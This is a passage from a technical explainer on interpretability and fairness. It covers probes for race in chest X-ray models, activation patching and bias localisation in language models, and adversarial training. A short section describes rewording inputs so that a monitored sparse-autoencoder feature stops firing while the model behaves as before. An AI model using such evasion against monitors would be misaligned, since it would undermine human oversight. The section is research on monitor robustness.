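The robust model is much easier to explain almost completely, but a rough explanation of it takes more connections. The ratios are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, though the advantage at high faithfulness also appeared in other robust models and with different training text. Still, 2,000 connections is a lot to inspect for one simple behaviour. The robust model was also worse at another task, comparing years, where the score fell from 0.671 to 0.442. A lower autoencoder error did not always go with a smaller circuit, which weakens the case for judging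 a network by that error alone.

### Attacks on the explanation itself

Sparse autoencoder features can also be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to a language model's input could manipulate these features in most of the scenarios tested, without notably changing the model's own activations. For example, if a lender monitors a feature its auditors have labelled "mentions debt", someone could reword an application so that the feature stops activating while the model processes the text almost exactly as before. Li and colleagues warn that such features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

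Good average performance does not rule out this problem. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that mathematical guarantees for computing with superposed features average over feature combinations chosen independently of how the network stores them. An attacker can instead choose the combinations that interfere most. The paper also notes that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without having found the features the network uses.

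An engineer who suspects that certain features caused an attack to succeed should run the network on the altered image, reset those features to their values on the original image, and check whether the network gives the correct answer again. Resetting the same number of other active features would serve as a control.

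## Finding demographic information inside a network and testing whether it is used

A network's activations can reveal a person's race or sex even if its decisions don't depend on either. Information that the network ignores can't explain an error gap between groups, and removing it won't close the gap. A linear probe can usually find such information, but only an intervention on the activations can test whether the network uses it. The results of both methods are easy to over-interpret.

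### What a linear probe measures

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a finished network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a classifier to them:

$$P(\text{group A} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random member of group A a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

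Suppose a network's last layer has two units, and the network diagnoses a disease from their sum, $h_1 + h_2$. If the difference $h_1 - h_2$ is always positive for men and negative for women, a probe can identify sex perfectly. But a man with activations (3, 1) and a woman with activations (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4. The network encodes sex in the same units it uses for diagnosis, but sex has no effect on the score.

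A high AUC may also have little to do with what the network learned. The probe learns its own weights, and demographic information in the input may survive almost any network's processing. Researchers should therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights and on one trained for an unrelated task. They should test it on people not in its training data, and check that the groups are otherwise similar. If one group is younger on average, a probe that detects only age will predict race better than chance.

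### Recognising race from medical images

Radiologists generally assumed they could not tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained whole networks to predict the race that patients had reported. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for the collection used in training and 0.91 to 0.98 for other hospitals. On chest CT scans, it was 0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

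Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations by giving some models only a suspected clue and others either altered images or a restricted set of images.

| What the model had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.91–0.95 |
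| Chest X-rays without the brightest areas, mostly bone | about 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Chest X-rays, after training on data with equal disease distributions | 0.75 |

The researchers could not find the signal in any one part of the image either. With only one ninth of the image, networks were usually almost as accurate as with the whole image. Networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, even when radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays.

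These results show that no suspected clue is sufficient by itself, but Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that many weak clues could still add up. The value in the last row of the table is also lower than expected if disease played no part. Equalising the diseases may have left less training data, which could explain some of the drop.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) later found that the technical settings used to take an X-ray affect race prediction, and that correcting for them makes diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. One such factor is the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, from front to back, while patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front. If patients from one racial group are more often very ill when they reach the hospital,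 the beam direction will help to predict race.

Overall brightness also matters. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the shapes in the image, kept only the number of pixels at each grey level, and could still predict race better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in the average pixel values of different tissues, but a full count of grey levels contains much more information than an average.

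How networks recognise race may differ between kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could not predict race accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Its experiments suggest that the networks' limited success came from recognising characteristics such as age and sex, which differed between the racial groups. In MRI scans of the heart, networks recognised race very accurately, but mostly from parts of the image outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that accuracy stayed high after researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped tightly around it. Attribution maps had highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts.

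Researchers trained all these networks to identify race. A network trained only to diagnose disease may not encode race, so researchers need to test its activations separately.

### Probing networks trained to detect disease

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained a network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 127,118 images of 42,884 patients from the public CheXpert dataset. They then trained probes to predict race from the 1,024 activations of the network's last hidden layer, and repeated this with three other networks as controls.

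| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The figures are AUCs for telling each group from the other two. The ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays, yet its activations were just as informative about race as the disease network's, and even random weights preserved much of the signal. The AUC of 0.78 therefore does not show that the disease network had learned to recognise race. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network on disease, race and sex together, its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher on average than the probe's, so the ordinary disease network had kept far less information about race than it could have.

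Glocker and colleagues also examined the error gaps. A false positive on the network's "no finding" output means that it calls a sick patient healthy. With one threshold for everyone, this happened to 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients with disease in CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the rates were 25% and 19%. However, the Black patients in both collections were younger on average, and the groups had different rates of disease. When the researchers drew new test sets from the same patients to balance race, age and disease, the CheXpert gap disappeared and the MIMIC-CXR rates became 21% and 20%.

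Balancing did not remove the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, the network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in white patients before balancing, and 72% and 78% afterwards. To see whether race might explain the gap, Glocker and colleagues looked at the main directions in which the activations varied. The direction that best separated sick from healthy patients showed no obvious pattern by race, although statistical tests found some weaker associations, including a shift in the pleural effusion score for Black patients. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the network used race. Wrong labels could also produce such a gap, for instance if doctors had missed the condition more often in Black patients. Balancing the test set would not correct those labels.

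*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, argues that encoding demographic information leads to gaps between groups. It probes models for chest X-rays, skin and eyes, and finds the information in all of them. But Glocker and colleagues found nearly the same probe results in a network that had never been trained on X-rays, so the presence of the information does not by itself show that encoding it leads to the gaps.

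A better test than a single probe is to vary how strongly a model encodes the attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* compares the strength of encoding with measures of fairness across models. If the error gap between old and young patients grows as age becomes easier to read from the activations, the model may be using age as a shortcut. This is closer to an experiment, but whatever makes a model encode age more strongly may also change it in other ways.

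Image preprocessing can also affect the probe's result. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race more, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. Neither method changed the AUC for race much on new images from MIMIC-CXR, so a probe result applies to a particular combination of network and data.

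### Three ways to change the activations

Suppose a language model scores two job applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. It gives Anna 2.0 and Amina 1.4. A researcher can look for the source of the 0.6 difference by activation patching, which means replacing some activations from one run with those from another:

1. Run the model on Anna's application and save its activations.
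2. Run it on Amina's application, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the model continue as usual, and record the new score.

If Amina's score rises to 1.7, the component accounts for (1.7 − 1.4)/(2.0 − 1.4), or half of the difference. Because the researcher changed nothing else, this is causal evidence about these two applications. It does not show that the component represents ethnicity, since the component could be responding to how common a name is. The shares of different components may not add up to 100%, because later parts of the model combine the components' outputs non-linearly.

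Researchers can test whether a model depends on a component by removing it, which means setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If the difference between Anna and Amina persists, other components may carry the same information. The difference may also disappear only because the removal damaged the model so badly that it can no longer tell good applications from bad ones. Researchers should therefore remove other components of similar size for comparison and check the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

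A sparse autoencoder allows a narrower change, to a single feature. To change the strength of feature $j$ from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, the researcher adds the difference to the original activations along the feature's direction $v_j$:

$$h' = h + (a_j' - a_j)\,v_j$$

If a feature labeled "female applicant" has a strength of 3, subtracting $3v_j$ turns it off. If the score then changes, this direction affects the output. But the label is an interpretation, usually based on the texts that activate the feature most, and a feature labeled "female applicant" might respond to words about nursing instead. If the score stays the same, the model may still use gender through other features.

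### Removing race from chest X-ray models

Many medical systems now start from foundation models, which developers train on large datasets and reuse for many tasks. These models may contain more demographic information than networks trained for one purpose. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences between the sexes and between racial groups in one such model's activations than in those of a network trained on CheXpert. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a probe on another foundation model identified patients' demographics from 480 chest X-rays better than three experienced radiologists did.

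Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether diagnosis depends on this information. They took activations from six models for 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images and trained linear classifiers to detect ten findings. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they predicted the activations from the characteristic, subtracted the prediction, and trained the diagnostic classifiers again. Their measure of dependence is the resulting loss of accuracy:

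$$D = \text{AUC}(h) - \text{AUC}(h - \hat h_{\text{characteristic}})$$

| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the network and one of the least useful for diagnosis. Heart failure was harder to read but much more useful, probably because it produces visible changes in the chest that overlap with the findings. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in how much the network relied on that characteristic.

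The diagnostic classifiers were about equally accurate with and without the linear race signal. But Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers after each removal, and these could have compensated by using other features, so the result doesn't quite show that the original classifiers ignored race. The removal was also incomplete, since a small non-linear network could still identify sex and race from the altered activations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The linear diagnostic classifiers could not use that remaining information, but if a hospital fine-tuned the whole model, the fine-tuned model might use it.

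The removal barely changed the racial gap in diagnostic accuracy. The difference in AUC between the best and worst of four groups was 0.071 before and 0.070 afterwards. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) increased it to 0.079. Some of this gap is probably noise, since the groups had similar average AUCs across all findings (0.752 to 0.767), and picking the best and worst group for each finding exaggerates the differences.

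AUC also does not depend on where a hospital sets its threshold. If a model's scores for Black patients are all slightly too low, its AUC within that group is unchanged, but the model misses more of their disease. To examine the gap that Glocker and colleagues found for pleural effusion, a removal test would have to compare error rates at the threshold in use. Removing race as a remedy raises further questions, but the removal tests give little support to the idea that these classifiers need race to diagnose disease.

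### Locating bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Language models are easier to experiment on because a researcher can change a demographic word and leave the rest of the text alone. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2 with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a word's effect on the output passes through a given component. They traced gender bias to a small share of the model's neurons and attention heads, which move information between words. This raised hopes that developers could repair a biased model by editing a few parts.

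*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) tested how well such findings hold in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2, a later model from Meta. The researchers gave the models sentence openings such as "Afghan people are so", covering 224 nationalities, and used a separate classifier to judge whether each likely next word made the sentence positive or negative. For gender, they used 320 professions and counted male and female words.

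They looked for the connections, or edges, between components that mattered most to these completions. For an edge with activation $e$ and a bias measure $L$, patching replaces $e$ with its value from a sentence about a nationality for which the models showed no bias (Emirati). Patching every edge separately would take too long, so Chandna and colleagues estimated the effects from a gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{replacement}} - e_{\text{original}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

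This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together. Like the one-step attack on images, it assumes the model is almost linear over the distance of the change.

Chandna and colleagues describe the bias as "highly localized". The important edges were mostly in layers 2 to 6 of the small GPT-2, but in 14 layers of Llama 2 (0 to 11 and 30 to 31). (The paper lists each of these 14 layers as holding over 20% of the important edges, which is impossible.) Reducing the bias measure by 90% required altering up to 40% of the edges in the small GPT-2 and Llama 2, and 60% in the large GPT-2. Some edges clearly matter more than others, but a repair that alters 40% of a model's edges is hardly targeted.

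The measure makes the result harder to interpret. For most of the analysis, it was the total probability of positive or male words among the ten most likely next words, not a comparison between groups. It can therefore fall either because the model treats nationalities more equally or because the model can no longer complete the sentence sensibly.

The important edges also depended on wording. Adding "As expected" to the start of the nationality sentences hardly changed their meaning, but the new set of edges overlapped very little with the original. The edges for gender bias were more consistent, overlapping substantially between a sentence about a mistake and one about a miracle. Edges for gender and nationality had little in common.

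Chandna and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with the test sentences. The bias stayed the same, but the edges that appeared to produce it changed. An auditor who has located a bias in one version of a model would therefore need to repeat the analysis after every update.

Disrupting the top edges had uneven effects. In the small GPT-2, disrupting 400 edges reduced nationality bias by 36%, but performance also fell by 23% on judging whether sentences are grammatical and by 20% on recognising names. In Llama 2, disrupting 3,000 edges reduced bias on the "As expected" sentences by 35% with almost no loss of performance on either task. In the large GPT-2, disrupting edges increased bias on the original sentences by 9%.

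### Race and ethnicity cues in clinical notes

Race often enters a text indirectly, through a person's language or country of birth. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied both kinds of cue in Qwen2.5 from China, Mistral from France and Llama 3.1 from the United States, which each have 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used statements about minority groups and sentences from real clinical notes.

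They began with linear probes, which gave them a direction for each group. For each direction, they took the 20 neurons in the last four layers that write in most nearly the same direction. To label a neuron, they looked at the 20 words whose probability it raises most, and kept the neuron if those words seemed to fit the group.

Some neurons were easy to label, such as one that promotes "Black" and "African", but others needed more guesswork. In all three models, Hu and colleagues assigned neurons that promote "colonial" and related words to Native Americans, though such neurons might respond just as much to a history of India. When they ran texts about each group through the models, the neurons labelled Latino responded clearly to texts about Latinos in Qwen and Llama, but many of those labelled Asian or Native American responded weakly or even negatively to texts about their own group.

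Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer a patient's race from notes containing only indirect cues. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, and Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common error was classifying white patients as Black, which it did 16 times. The researchers reversed the effect of the neurons linked to the wrong answer and multiplied it by five. This corrected all 27 of Qwen's errors, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Because Mistral made only 16 of these errors, its true correction rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

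These neurons can clearly influence the answer, but the experiment is weak evidence that they caused the mistakes. The models had three options, so once the wrong one is suppressed, guessing between the other two would be right half the time. Suppressing "Asian" could also make the model misclassify patients who are Asian, and the correction rates would not show this because they cover only patients it had already got wrong.

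The Llama results give the clearest reason to doubt that a component caused an error just because changing it corrects the error. Intervening on neurons linked to explicit words such as "Asian" fixed most of Llama's errors, but these neurons were slightly negative on average before the intervention. They were already pushing the model away from the answer "Asian", and the intervention made them push harder. Neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were active in the expected direction, but reversing them helped less.

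Hu and colleagues conclude that information about race is spread over many units, and that developers cannot control biased behaviour by editing a few neurons. They note that they tested only the guessing of race. They did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, which matters more for patients. In their review of the field, they write that Ahsan and Wallace have explored sparse autoencoder features as another way to reveal racial bias in clinical models.

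### Judgements of competence that don't reach the output

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in how a model represents a user's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences written by supposed beginners, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction $e$. A user's expertise score is how far the activations point along it:

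$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\|e\|}$$

They tested this in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3, using 100 questions from each of 20 professions. Adding $e$ to the activations made the answers more complex in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3, and subtracting it made them simpler. Shifting the activations along $e$ also affected hiring decisions on 111 CVs for an IT job, so the direction has some general influence on behaviour.

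| Model | Hired normally | Hired with $e$ added | Hired with $e$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.6% | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.3% | 98.9% | 41.2% |

Fuentes and Mueller then added a demographic description to each question, such as "I'm a woman". Gemma 2 2B gave higher expertise scores to users described as white or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The complexity of the answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender, and hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

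They conclude that tests of outputs can underestimate bias inside a model. The evidence for race and gender is weaker than this suggests, because the caption to the paper's main results reports no significant differences for either. The expertise direction also doesn't represent the same thing in every setting. In the hiring task, candidates Llama 3 rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

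Even a real difference in scores might be too small to affect hiring much. Suppose adding 10 units of expertise raises the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, and the scores of two groups differ by 0.2 units. If the effect is proportional, that difference would change the hiring rate by half a percentage point, or about half an applicant in 111. Researchers could test this by shifting the activations by the actual difference between the groups and measuring the change in the hiring rate.

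Fuentes and Mueller reply that such differences could affect decisions later, for example after fine-tuning or under adversarial prompts. This is plausible, since both have brought back other behaviour that developers had trained out of models, but their experiments don't test it. An internal difference without any difference in decisions is a reason to test more kinds of decision, but it is not yet evidence that the model discriminates.

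### Groups without labels

A probe needs labelled examples of each group, and the smallest groups often have too few. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients for this reason, and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently. The clinical notes that Hu and colleagues used included three Native American or Alaska Native patients and no Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. Broad labels also cause problems. Russian was the most common language among white patients whose notes contained indirect cues, so the probes' "white" direction largely represented Russia and Eastern Europe.

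Researchers studying a language model can partly get around the shortage by writing the demographic group into the prompt, as Fuentes and Mueller did. They cannot similarly edit a chest X-ray to show how the same patient would look with a different self-reported race.

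## Training for robustness and its unequal effects on groups

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against adversarial examples. During training, developers alter inputs to fool the network and teach it to classify them correctly. The resulting networks are usually less accurate on normal inputs, and their accuracy falls much more for some classes of image than for others. It is less certain that accuracy also falls unequally across demographic groups, because most experiments have compared classes such as cats and cars.

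### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD:

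1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original, correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks because the weights have changed.

The attacks account for most of the computation in adversarial training. An ordinary training step needs a forward pass, a gradient for the activations and a gradient for the weights, which together take roughly three units of computation. An attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights, so it takes about two. Ten attack steps and one training step therefore take about 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary training step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at nine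 times for the usual ten-step attack.

Their training used the TRADES loss, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It treats robust error as the sum of two parts: mistakes on normal images, and "boundary errors", which are images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes the answer. The loss has a term for each:

$$\text{loss}(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

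KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the normal image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta = 1$, the two terms have equal weight and the total is 0.33. With $\beta = 6$, the total is 1.46, almost all of it from the divergence term.

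Developers can therefore use $\beta$ to choose how much accuracy on normal images to give up for robustness. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with $\beta$ set to 1 and to 6. The higher setting reduced the error rate under attack from 57.7% to 49.3%, but increased the error rate on normal images from 14.6% to 19.6%.

### The price in accuracy

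Papers on robust networks often omit the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design, which hides the loss in accuracy. Bunzel filled in these comparisons for the RobustBench leaderboard. Under L-infinity budgets, the robust networks were less accurate on normal images than their ordinary counterparts, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use a related design because no figure was available for the exact one. The CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points when only the ten networks with exact matches are counted.

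Robustness training lowers accuracy partly because the model stops using fragile patterns. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a task with two classes and 52 measurements per input. Four strong measurements average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 weak ones average +0.5 and −0.5. Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

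If the classes are equally common, the best ordinary classifier uses all 52 measurements and is wrong about 0.003% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.75 can reverse the average of each weak measurement, which raises the error rate to 89%. The best robust classifier ignores the weak measurements. It is wrong 31% of the time under attack and 2.3% of the time without one, so robustness lowers accuracy without an attack by about 2.3 points.

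More data would not help in this example, since both classifiers are already the best possible. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) similarly finds that, even with unlimited data, adversarial training can reduce the ordinary accuracy of a simple version of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

The size of the loss still depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests two networks that work out where a photograph was taken by finding similar pictures. Three passes of plain adversarial training lowered their accuracy on normal photographs by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while the paper's method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. If the loss must stay within 5 points, the paper's method gives 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack, and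 plain adversarial training gives no robust network within that limit. Plain training eventually reaches slightly higher accuracy under attack (56.1% and 58.3%), but loses about three times as much accuracy on normal photographs.

### What larger networks and more data can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether scale alone could make CIFAR-10 networks robust. From hundreds of training runs, they fitted a formula for the loss $L$ in terms of the number of weights $N$ and training images $D$:

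$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. In the fitted formula, better synthetic images lower $E$ without removing it, and robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Their best network reached 73.71%, a record at the time, using over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimated that getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$, roughly a billion times as many.

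Some of the remaining errors may be due to invalid test images. Three members of the research team correctly classified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. If people would get all the other images right, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. In some images the attack had erased the original object or drawn a recognisable object of another class. The researchers judged 727 images invalid, and without them the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. With only three participants, the close match between human accuracy and the predicted 90% limit may be partly luck.

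Later work has made more progress on larger collections of images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a model that matches pictures with captions from the web. To save computing, they began with small images and two attack steps, and finished with larger images and four steps. Without training on ImageNet labels, the model classified 74.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly without attack and 60.0% under attacks with a budget of 4/255. The best earlier robust model in their comparison, trained on ordinary web images and then briefly adversarially trained on ImageNet, got 42.5% right under attack.

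OpenAI's ordinary model of this kind scored 76.6% on normal photographs and zero under attack. The robust model is larger and learned from different data, so the 1.8-point difference on normal photographs isn't a clean measure of the accuracy lost to robustness. Many developers cannot afford to train such a model from scratch. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) presents a cheaper way to adapt existing models. It links the normal accuracy they lose in adaptation to changes in their deep layers, and proposes a lighter method that largely avoids the loss.

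### Testing whether one group is easier to attack

A network can be equally accurate for two groups and still be easier to fool for one of them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They measure it by the distance $d(x)$ from an input to the decision boundary, the point at which the network's answer changes. For a group $P$ and a distance $\tau$, they calculate the share of the group that the network classifies correctly and that lies farther than $\tau$ from the boundary:

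$$I_P(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{x \in P : \text{correct and } d(x) > \tau\}\big|}{|P|}$$

Suppose a network correctly classifies five people in each of two groups, at these distances from the boundary:

| Group | Distances | Share beyond 0.5 | Share beyond 1.15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 | 40% | 20% | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 80% | 0% | 0.8 |

The network is equally accurate on both groups in an ordinary test, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make it misclassify photographs of three people in A and only one in B. With a budget of 1.15, B is more vulnerable. Nanda and colleagues also compare the areas under the groups' curves, to avoid depending on one budget. When the network makes no errors, this area equals the average distance, so A scores 25% lower than B.

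The formula counts every misclassified person as unprotected, so an ordinary accuracy gap can look like robustness bias. To separate the two, a tester should also compare distances among correctly classified people only, as Nanda and colleagues do in their formal definition.

Nobody can calculate the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary must be at least as close as the adversarial example. Nanda and colleagues used DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, both of which search for a small L2 change. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit, but only for the smoothed classifier.

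They tested networks that guess people's age group from photographs, a task they describe as flawed in itself. On UTKFace, a collection labelled by race, gender and age, photographs of Black people were closer to the boundary than others in all the networks they trained, and photographs of Asian people were farther away. On Adience, which has labels for gender but not race, they found little difference between men and women.

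The UTKFace result could partly reflect age. The networks were more robust for children under 15 and less robust for people aged 40 to 60. If the photographs of one race include more children, the networks will appear more robust for that race even if race makes no difference. Comparing people of the same age would separate the effects of race and age. The networks were also not very accurate, at 66% to 71% on UTKFace and 46% to 51% on Adience.

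The distance estimates agree fairly well about which groups are more vulnerable. Nanda and colleagues checked them on a simple linear model whose true distances they could calculate. Each attack correctly identified whether a group was more or less vulnerable for 83% of the 151 groups, and smoothing did for 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. On deep networks, the two attacks agreed in 94% of comparisons. Attacks and smoothing agreed 73% to 74% of the time on UTKFace, 80% to 83% on Adience, and only 54% on CIFAR-100.

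These figures cover the direction of a gap but not its size. Of the 151 groups, 130 were CIFAR classes, so the overall rates mostly describe image categories such as trucks and animals. A tester who relies on one method could easily get the wrong answer for a demographic group with a small gap.

In the benefits agency's case, the relevant people are the licence holders whom an impostor might imitate. Suppose a tester attacks the records of 500 licence holders from each of two groups, with the same budget and number of attempts, and succeeds with 100 in one group and 60 in the other. The gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should repeat the test with a stronger attack, in case the first was worse at finding adversarial examples for one group.

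### Unequal gains and losses between classes

Adversarial training can protect some classes much better than others. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class.

| Class | Error on normal images, ordinary training | Error on normal images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
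| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so all its classes were equally unprotected. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy for every class in the table, but by only 17.3 points for cats, compared with 65.7 for cars. Cats also had the largest increase in error on normal images, at 23.5 points. A company whose network is never attacked would see only the added error on normal images.

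The gap in error rates between cats and cars on normal images grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, although the ratio fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes, so this wasn't an isolated result.

None of these classes is a demographic group. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face identification system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they didn't test such a system. Cats are hard to classify for many reasons, including their resemblance to dogs, and none of these reasons has an obvious counterpart in a comparison between ethnic groups.

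### Why spread and size matter

Xu and colleagues asked whether unequal errors were simply a side effect of lower overall accuracy. They analysed two equally common classes, one more variable than the other. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model and gives formulas for the best decision thresholds.

Suppose the network computes one number for each image. The numbers average −1 for the compact class, with a standard deviation of 1, and +1 for the spread-out class, with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can shift any image's number by 0.25. The table compares the threshold that minimises errors on unaltered images, the one that minimises errors under attack, and the one that equalises the two classes' errors on unaltered images.

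| Aim | Threshold | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest normal errors | 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.44 | 7.5% | 38.9% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| Equal errors | −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 31.6% |

The attacker moves both classes towards each other. Images in the compact class are packed closely around their average, so a threshold near them would leave many of them open to attack. The robust threshold therefore moves towards the spread-out class, which already had more errors. The gap between the classes grows from 24.4 to 31.4 points, but average normal error barely changes, so lower average accuracy doesn't explain the wider gap. In this example, moving the threshold raises robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

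Unequal size has a similar effect. In the task with 52 measurements, suppose one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. Hu, Wu and colleagues show that the rarer class's error rate on normal inputs is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln R}{2s} - a\right)$$

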